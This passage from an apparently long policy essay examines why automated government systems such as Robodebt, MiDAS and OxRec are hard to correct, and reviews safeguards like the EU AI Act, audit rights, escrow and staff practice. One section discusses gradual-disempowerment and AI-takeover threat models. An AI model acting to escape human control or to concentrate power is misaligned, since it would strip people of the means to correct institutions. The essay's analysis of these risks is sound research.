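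Pierson gives evidence that organizations last, but it is less useful for showing that they last for bad reasons. He cites Theda Skocpol's research on very large American membership associations. Of 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above Skocpol's size threshold a century or more after their founding. Some of those ten may have lasted because their members found them useful.

Dedyaev applies Pierson's theory to welfare programs and describes a ratchet toward control. An agency can count the fraud its software detects and put the savings in its next budget request, but it can't easily count the hardship that a more generous program prevented. Political pressure therefore favors control, and only a lawsuit, a new law or a scandal pushes the software back. Dedyaev's clearest example is Michigan's MiDAS, which began with one administrative decision. The agency stopped the automatic fraud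 findings after less than two years, and the legal fight over damages took up most of the nine years that Dedyaev counts as the time needed to reverse the system. The case is therefore better evidence that compensation is slow than that shutting a system down is slow.

### What automation adds

One advantage of human institutions is that the people who apply the current rule can usually learn to apply another. Automation gradually removes those people. If 10% of an office's staff leave each year and their replacements never learn to decide cases without the program, 59% of the staff can still do so after five years, 35% after ten, and 21% after fifteen. Even those who stay may get worse at it, as the study of Polish colonoscopy clinics suggested.

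*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies recently disclosed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was cutting its expert workforce. The cuts had political causes as well, but an agency that loses experts for any reason will find it harder to manage without its software.

Other systems also come to rely on a program's output. Many American schools enroll children in free meals automatically, using state records of who gets food assistance or Medicaid. If an eligibility program wrongly removes a family, the mistake can spread to the school's records, and correcting the original entry may not correct the school's copy. Whoever replaces the program also has to supply records that the schools' computers can read, or change those computers.

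Laws and budgets also adapt to the system. Under the First Step Act, the Bureau of Prisons can change the PATTERN risk assessment tool but can't go back to unaided judgment unless Congress changes the law. In Australia, the government had counted on more than A$1 billion in savings from the checks on welfare recipients that became Robodebt, so ending the scheme meant admitting that it would not get the money.

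Automation also changes, less visibly, who interprets the rules. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described three stages of this shift at two Dutch agencies, one handling student grants and the other traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and use their own judgment. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials enter the facts into a computer that restricts their choices. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer decides routine cases, the remaining staff mostly maintain the system or answer questions from the public, and discretion has moved to the designers who translate the law into code.

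Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, shows how much a designer's choice can matter. It bases each month's payment on the wages received in that month. If payday falls on a weekend or public holiday, an employer may pay early, and two monthly salaries can fall in the same assessment period. The system treated people as if their income had doubled and cut their benefit. Any caseworker could see what had happened, but the Department for Work and Pensions resisted making an exception, partly because it wanted to keep the calculation automatic. Four single mothers sued, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the refusal was irrational. The government then changed the regulations so that officials could move a salary into the right month.

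In one respect the designer's choice was easier to correct than a caseworker's, because a single ruling led to a change for everyone. If hundreds of officials had each misread the rule differently, the court's decision might never have reached some of them. But a large benefits system contains thousands of such choices. After the designers leave, the code may be the only complete record of them, and a new supplier has to work out which of its oddities come from law, which from policy and which from mistakes.

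### Do institutions respond because they need people?

So far the difficulty has been the cost of replacing a particular system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger argument, about why institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and if it treats them badly enough, they may strike, evade taxes or refuse orders.

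If AI takes over most of the work, people lose this second source of influence, and Kulveit and colleagues expect deliberate influence to weaken too. Institutions would then follow whatever incentives remained, such as profit or military strength, and AI would help them do so more efficiently. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder to correct another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to change the laws that protect workers. Eventually, people might be unable to secure even their own survival, although no AI had tried to seize power.

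The comparison with states that live on oil revenue offers some support, because these governments depend less on taxing their citizens and many are unresponsive to them. However, political scientists disagree about whether oil is the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which fits Pierson's view that the order of events matters. An institution that people can already hold to account may be more likely than a new one to stay accountable after it stops depending on them economically.

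The benefits scandals are another test, because many of the victims had little economic power over the state. Australian welfare recipients could hardly force a change by refusing to work, but courts and public criticism still ended Robodebt. This suggests that deliberate influence can be enough by itself. However, ending the scheme took four years, and the state might have responded faster if it had needed something from the people it harmed.

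Dependence on staff is also a weaker protection than the argument implies, because an institution may need its employees' work without listening to them, as Sandra Palmen found at the Dutch tax authority. Still, her memo later became evidence of what officials had known, and a program carrying out the same policy would probably not have written one.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper, Tom Davidson objects to the final steps of its argument. Even if people no longer earned wages, some would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax the income. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control and would be few enough to coordinate. Davidson therefore thinks a small group of people is more likely to end up with most of the power, unless the AI systems have the wrong goals. He guesses that everyone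 losing control, even though AI does what it should, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

A defender of the argument could answer that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can keep formal power after losing actual control. British officials still act in the king's name, but the king doesn't direct them. The comparison is imperfect, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution rather than through gradual, unnoticed change. Under Davidson's alternative, a few people would control the institutions and need nobody else. Ordinary people would then have no more power to get a mistake corrected, such as a wrongly refused benefit, than if nobody was in control.

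Davidson also argues that society can deal with gradual harms as they appear, with help from AI, an assumption Collingridge questioned. A slow harm gives people more time, but they can use it only if they notice the harm and still have the means to act. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related objection, that the scenario includes the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leaves out the resistance it would provoke. The record supports this objection better than Davidson's argument, since protests and lawsuits contributed to many of the 61 cancellations that Joanna Redden and colleagues found. But the people who won those cancellations relied on independent courts and a free press, and agencies often had staff who could take the work back.

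The argument's forecast that humanity will lose control depends on several steps that nobody has been able to test. Its narrower claim, that an agency becomes harder to correct as it depends on fewer people, is more plausible, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

### Why leaving may be getting easier

Some recent changes work against entrenchment. Several companies sell language models that can do much the same work, which helped the Pentagon drop Claude. If an agency keeps its records elsewhere and can test a new model on old cases, the increasing returns to staying with one supplier are fairly small.

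Changing models may not get rid of an error. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An agency that switches vendors because of a mistake should check whether the new model makes it too.

AI can also make replacing old code faster. In 2025 Celal Ziftci and colleagues at Google reported on 39 code migrations that three developers carried out over a year. A language model generated about 74% of the 595 changes, and the developers estimated that it halved the time they needed. Airbnb used a model to convert nearly 3,500 test files in six weeks, a job it had expected to take a year and a half by hand.

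Developers' estimates of time saved can be badly wrong. In a randomized trial published the same year by the research organization METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Models have improved greatly since then. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude, working in parallel, had written a C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took about two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux operating system.

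Carlini's agents had extensive tests and could check their results against an established compiler. A benefits agency usually has no such standard. It can ask an agent to reproduce the old system exactly, but then the new one will have the same faults. A perfect translation of Robodebt would have issued the same false debts. To do better, somebody who knows the law has to decide what the right answers are. In 2025 researchers at Georgetown University tested whether language models could turn American benefits rules into code and found the results still needed human experts. Those models are now out of date, but better programming doesn't settle what an ambiguous rule should mean.

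Programming is also only part of the switching cost. The agency in the earlier example would spend £200 million on a move that saves £10 million a year, and would need 20 years to recover the cost. Suppose 40% of the £200 million goes on programming and the rest on checking records, training staff, testing and running two systems at once. If AI halved the cost of programming, the move would cost £160 million and the agency would recover it in 16 years. Even if AI made programming free, recovering the cost would take 12 years. AI would have to make the other work cheaper too before this agency had a strong financial reason to move.

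AI may also make the old system easier to understand. Morgan Stanley said in 2025 that an AI tool that describes old code in plain English had processed nine million lines and saved its developers 280,000 hours. Caputo makes a broader argument about government. Agencies need experts to deal with complicated problems, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts and the public to follow. Courts have responded by demanding records and written reasons, which have themselves become too long to read. Changing one number in the government's air quality standards took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page explanation. Caputo argues that AI could search such a record, translate the technical parts and point out the assumptions that matter, so that outsiders could check the substance of a decision instead of its paperwork.

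This seems right about finding and diagnosing errors, and it could help a claimant's lawyer as much as a judge. It would not by itself give anyone the power to order a change. A summary can leave out the one assumption that matters, and an agency that uses AI to write longer explanations could cancel much of the advantage.

Simple tools can remain replaceable for a long time. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates American sentencing tools "adequate" on whether people can correct them, because a statistician can retrain or replace them without much technical difficulty. The main obstacle to correcting them is that no single authority is responsible for all the courts that use them. These are one analyst's ratings, but PATTERN's history supports them, since the consultants had a corrected formula ready well before the attorney general approved it.

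### Evidence and alternatives

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) describes two conditions an institution must meet to correct a technology it has committed to. Evidence of a problem must reach someone who must respond and has the power to act, which Tran calls authoritative corrigibility. A workable alternative must also still exist, which Tran calls retained option value.

Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. In one, a committee can order staff to stop using a system, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it. In the other, the hospital could easily switch to another system, but nobody is obliged to consider evidence that the current one is faulty. Each hospital is stuck with its current system, but for a different reason, so the remedy for one would not help the other.

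The cases in earlier sections can be sorted in the same way.

| | Workable alternative | No workable alternative yet |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence led those in charge to act | OxRec, 2025–26 | Horizon after the 2019 ruling |
| Evidence did not lead them to act | Robodebt before late 2019 | Horizon before the 2019 ruling |

By 2020, a court had already told the Post Office what was wrong, so better inspection tools would have helped it little. Being able to choose between rival suppliers would also not have helped Australians while officials disregarded the tribunal decisions against income averaging.

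Tran regards a list of other vendors, or a contractual right to leave, as weak evidence that an agency has a workable alternative. Stronger evidence would be that the agency has tested moving its data, set aside money to keep the service running, and retained staff with the necessary skills. These preparations cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and budget officials may see them as waste. Tran also found that national statistics on AI leave both conditions largely unmeasured, so nobody knows how many agencies meet them.

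### Changing the supplier or going back to people

Tran lists moving to another provider and returning to a simpler process as separate options, and the difference matters more as AI improves. Competition between providers makes switching easier, but it may also make it harder to return decisions to people, because an agency that can always buy another model has less reason to pay for staff who can work without one.

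Switching to another supplier doesn't help if the problem is automation itself. A court might rule that a person must decide certain cases, or every available model might make the same mistake. The agency then needs people to make the decisions, and it may not be able to get them quickly.

Suppose an office decides 100,000 cases a year, and one official can decide 500 a year by hand. Without the program, the office would need 200 officials, but it has kept only 40 since automating. If it switches off the program and can train 40 more at the start of each following year, it will not have all 200 until year five.

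| Year | Officials | Cases decided | Cases waiting at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| 3 | 120 | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| 4 | 160 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

By the time 200 officials are in place, two years' worth of cases are waiting, and the officials can only keep the backlog from growing. If the program got 5% of its 100,000 cases a year wrong, it would make 5,000 mistakes a year, but switching it off leaves 80,000 people without any decision in the first year alone. A director who cares about the claimants could therefore reasonably keep the faulty program running.

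## Rules and contract terms that keep a system correctable

The office in that example was stuck because years earlier it had stopped training people to decide cases. Preparing for a failure costs an agency least before it signs a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale and the agency still has experienced staff. Laws can require similar preparations from agencies that would rather save the money. Researchers have tested very few of these safeguards, and each helps with only some steps of correction.

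### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including tools for estimating whether somebody will reoffend and for deciding who gets public benefits. Some requirements apply to the provider, which develops or sells the system, and others to the deployer, the institution that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the regulator,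 and suspend use.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to keep analyzing how their system performs for as long as it exists. Under the Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers.

The duty to suspend would have made the biggest difference in the OxRec case, if it had applied, because the Dutch probation service kept using the tool for seven months after the inspectorate's warning. But a law can't give an agency the working arrangements it needs to operate without its software.

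The provider's duty to correct could also settle some arguments over whether a repair fixes a defect or is a change the customer should pay for. Under the Act, the provider must correct a system that fails the legal requirements, even if it is exactly the system the customer ordered.

The oversight duties look weaker, since Green found that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. The Act tries to counter automation bias by having providers help overseers stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an overseer who has five minutes for each file may still approve the score despite knowing about automation bias.

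Six months is also a short time to keep logs. OxRec predicts reoffending over two years, and its faults lasted seven years. A probation service that deleted its logs after six months could neither check the predictions nor find the people with wrong scores. The Act requires a period that suits the system's purpose, so courts should keep logs for longer, although data protection law may limit this. Monitoring is also limited because police forces don't have to hand over sensitive operational data.

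Under the Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the regulator, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. A law professor who suspects a problem, as Gijs van Dijck did, has no such right. The Commission's AI Office can fine companies under its direct supervision up to 5% of their average daily turnover for every day they disobey an order. Daily penalties did little to speed up Dutch childcare compensation because there were too few assessors. They may work better on a company that is able to comply but unwilling.

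The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet say how well they work. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. Both dates come from its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as predicting reoffending | December 2, 2027 |
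| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already in use by then | Once their design changes significantly |
| Systems already in use that are meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030, even without a change |

The delay occurred partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The law professor Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time.

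The rule for older systems could discourage repairs. Suppose a probation service finds in January 2028 that it should re-estimate all the weights in a tool it has used for years. If that counts as a significant change, the full duties apply at once, whereas the service may have until August 2030 if it only patches the worst error.

### Is a fixed formula AI?

The probation service and the inspectorate disagreed about whether the Act would cover OxRec. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce predictions or decisions. The inspectorate concluded that OxRec qualifies, because its developers used a statistical method to derive its weights from prisoners' records. It decided that three tools used in sexual offense cases do not qualify, because people had devised their scoring rules.

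Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, doubt that the Act so clearly excludes OxRec. The Act doesn't require a system to keep learning, and most machine learning systems, like OxRec's formula, don't change after installation. A better argument for excluding OxRec is that its designers chose the questions and how to combine them, so the computer only set the weights. A neural network can identify groups its designers didn't specify, such as young people with many convictions. But computer scientists classify naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, as machine learning, even though it also only sets weights.

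Bijlsma and colleagues warn that a broad reading could extend the Act to ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one would leave out scores that can affect a person's liberty, even though the Act was written partly to regulate them. The Commission's guidelines lean toward the broad reading but aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice will eventually have to decide.

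The Act also doesn't cover a risk tool that staff complete on paper, because its definition requires a "machine-based system". Yet the paper version of a tool can be the less reliable one, as it was when American prison staff scored PATTERN by hand.

The Act also exempts systems that only carry out rules written by people. Bijlsma and colleagues think this exemption is meant for simple programs, such as one that sorts a list of customers. But it might well exempt a European version of Robodebt, whose averaging was a fixed calculation that officials chose. A law about AI can therefore fail to cover programs that do as much damage as systems that learn from data.

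### Canada's impact assessment

Canadian federal agencies must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated decision system. This questionnaire covers matters such as whether the system affects people's rights, uses sensitive data or allows appeals. The answers add up to a score, which places the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, and at Levels III and IV an official must make the final decision. The assessment mainly helps with detection, because it makes an agency look for likely errors in advance and publish its answers.

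The scoring can work against its purpose, because an agency that describes its safeguards well can be released from one of them. An agency that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards may take 15% off its impact score. A system with 55% of the maximum impact score would be at Level III, which begins just above 50%. The deduction lowers its score to 55% × 0.85 = 46.75%, which is Level II, where no official has to make the final decision.

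Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the published assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasized transparency and limited effects, but applicants couldn't tell how the government had reached its decisions, so they compared cases and guessed at the rules. Their experience also depended heavily on their home country, and long waits disrupted their lives in ways the assessment barely captured.

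The Reddit posts are good evidence that publishing an assessment doesn't give people enough information to find a mistake in their own case, though Reddit users are not a fair sample of applicants and their posts can't show how often the system was wrong. Canada also has a dispute over definitions. Immigration lawyers have complained about Chinook, which condenses visa files for officers, but the government describes it as an Excel-based tool that makes no decisions and is not AI.

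### The American rules on buying AI

A buyer can demand some of these protections without waiting for a law. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave federal agencies instructions for doing so in memorandum M-25-22. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers several parts of the contract:

- Licenses: agencies should define their rights to the system so as to avoid lock-in.
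- Access: whatever the agency needs to run and monitor the system must remain available for as long as necessary.
- Data: the vendor may never train commercial AI on the agency's nonpublic data without its explicit consent.
- Portability: agencies should pay attention to whether they can move their data and connect the system to others.

These terms mostly help agencies leave a contract, although continued access to monitoring also helps them detect problems. They apply to contracts that agencies put out to bid from September 30, 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews them. Including renewals is valuable because old contracts are often the hardest to leave.

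The memorandum has large exceptions. It excludes national security systems, so it would not have helped the Pentagon replace Claude on classified networks. It binds federal agencies but not the states, which sign the contracts for Medicaid eligibility software. The strictest federal safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for a decision with serious consequences. In August 2026 the government's personnel office said that tools that help evaluate job applicants probably fall outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A score can influence thousands of decisions without being subject to the strictest safeguards, because an official makes each decision.

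No replacement for the memorandum appeared on the White House list of budget office memoranda as of July 2026. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, has since added its own AI contract language, in effect from October 19, 2026. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the language includes some changes industry groups wanted. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had criticized a draft because it might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Allowing open-source AI would also help keep systems correctable, because an agency can keep its own copy of an open model and rerun old cases on it. It is too early to know whether either set of rules has made any federal system easier to leave.

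### Audit, escrow and exit

An audit right lets the agency, or an inspector it appoints, run the installed program on invented cases and read its code, test results and change history. This helps them detect and diagnose errors. The Dutch inspectors who found OxRec's mistakes had this kind of access, but Eric Loomis did not when he wanted to challenge his COMPAS score. The right should extend to the vendor's suppliers, because a company selling a benefits assistant may rent its language model from another company.

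Under a code escrow agreement, the vendor deposits its source code with an independent company, which releases it to the customer if a specified event occurs, usually the vendor's bankruptcy or an end to support. Escrow is meant to let the customer keep running and repairing the system without the vendor.

Source-code escrow is a weak safeguard unless the agency has the deposit tested. The deposit may be out of date or lack the instructions for turning the code into a working program, so the escrow company should try to build the program from it after every major update. Escrow contracts also don't usually release the code when a solvent vendor is slow to repair a fault, which is the most common problem. An agency could add a condition that covers this, such as a failure to fix a serious error within 90 days. Even complete code is of limited use without people who understand it. A company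 whose main asset is a large language model is unlikely to deposit the model's weights, and few benefits offices could run them.

An exit plan sets out how the agency would leave its vendor. It should require the vendor to hand over the records in a format other systems can read and to help with the move for a fixed period at an agreed price. The agency has far more bargaining power over that price before it signs the contract than ten years later. The agency could best test the plan by loading a copy of its records into another system once a year and counting how many cases arrive complete.

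Using more than one supplier, as the Pentagon now does for its language models, makes it easier to leave any one of them and can also help detect errors. Suppose two models each get 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases, so comparing their answers exposes 95% of the first model's mistakes. If they share many weaknesses and are both wrong in 2% of cases, the comparison exposes only 60%. Staff would then have to check the 6% of cases in which the models disagree. That is a good use of their time, but the shared errors stay hidden, and the agency pays for two systems.

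### What vendors disclose

Many buyers begin by asking the vendor to describe its own product, which is cheaper than an audit. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has a standard form for this called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

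Vendors were best at describing what their products were for. Twenty-two of the 39 forms got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those included a way of measuring performance. Some vendors that gave figures reported time saved instead of accuracy, and none had tested its system on a publicly available data set.

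The interviews help explain this. The coalition publishes the forms in a searchable registry, and vendors saw them as a chance to attract customers but also worried about revealing sensitive information to competitors. Some buyers had little interest in technical details. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is useful for starting a conversation but can't replace an evaluation. An agency could learn more by asking each bidder to process a few hundred of the agency's old cases, with names removed, and comparing the results with answers its own staff have checked.

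### Registers, reviews and expiry dates

A public algorithm register lists the systems that a government uses. Registers help people detect problems, since people can't question a system they don't know about. De Troya and colleagues studied a Dutch municipality's register, which had entries for 18 systems in use and two retired ones. It described the systems' data, legal basis and complaints procedures.

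But Rotterdam's auditors found it unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform, and other researchers have found that entries contain too little information or are too technical. Registers may be more useful to the officials who fill them in. De Troya and colleagues cite research in which registers had a "disciplinary effect", because agencies had to take stock of their systems and check that someone was managing the risks. If the probation service had been asked who was responsible for OxRec, it would have had to admit that nobody was. A register would help outsiders more if each entry also included the date and result of the latest accuracy test and a list of known faults.

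Mandatory revalidation would supply those results. PATTERN's yearly review shows that revalidation can detect problems, but also that a known disparity can persist from one review to the next.

Small agencies have too few cases to check a tool's predictions alone. If a tool predicts that 40% of a group will reoffend and the true figure is 45%, an agency has to follow about 760 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A town that assesses 100 people a year would need nearly eight years, so towns using the same tool should pool their data.

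An expiry date adds some weight to the review. Permission to use the system ends unless somebody with authority renews it, ideally after seeing evidence that it still works, so critics don't have to persuade somebody to stop it. Several surveillance powers from the USA PATRIOT Act lapsed this way in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on renewing them. But the Post Office kept postponing the end of its Horizon contract because branches had nothing else to use. An expiry date is a real threat only if the agency could manage without the system, so the decision should come early enough to leave time to find a replacement.

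### Keeping people in practice

The most direct way to ensure that staff can take over is to have them decide some cases without the program. Airlines face the same problem, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. The EU AI Act requires training for overseers but not practice in deciding cases unaided.

The office described earlier has 100,000 cases a year, 40 remaining officials and a program that decides every case. If the office sends a random 5% of cases to the officials, each gets 125 a year, about a quarter of a full workload. Together, that is the work of ten full-time jobs. At €80,000 a job, it would cost €800,000 a year, or €8 for each of the office's 100,000 cases.

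The office also gets a continuous test of the program for that money, because it can run the program on the same 5,000 cases after the officials have decided them and investigate the differences. If the office has to switch the program off, it will have only 40 of the 200 officials it needs, but they can start on the most urgent cases immediately and train the newcomers. No one seems to have measured how much practice a benefits officer needs to stay competent, so the 5% is a guess.

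### Cost and paperwork

Critics object that such safeguards are expensive. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, a Korean news report (송, 2026), gives an estimate of about €29,300 a year for making one high-risk system comply with the EU AI Act. The burden depends on how many people the system affects. The cost would be 67 cents for each of OxRec's 43,500 assessments a year, but €293 per case for a town with 100 cases a year, which might reasonably decide to do without the software. Sharing one approved system and one set of tests among many towns would lower that cost, but any remaining fault would then affect all of them.

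The objection about paperwork is harder to answer, because an agency can complete an impact assessment, publish a register entry and name an overseer without finding a single error. The documents may reassure people who ought to be worried. A policy can also let officials waive its requirements. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI policy, including its bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

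A short calculation shows how much the quality of a review matters. Suppose an agency reviews a system every *T* years, a fault can begin at any time between reviews, and each review has a probability *q* of finding it. On average, the agency waits half an interval for the first review, and then another full interval for each review that misses the fault. The average detection lag is

*T* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

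A fault stays in place for 3.5 years on average if a yearly review has a one-in-four chance of finding it, but for 1.5 years if a review every three years always finds it. An agency with a limited budget should therefore spend it on checks that a faulty system would fail, such as recalculating scores by hand, rerunning old cases and rehearsing a move to another supplier, even if it can run them less often.
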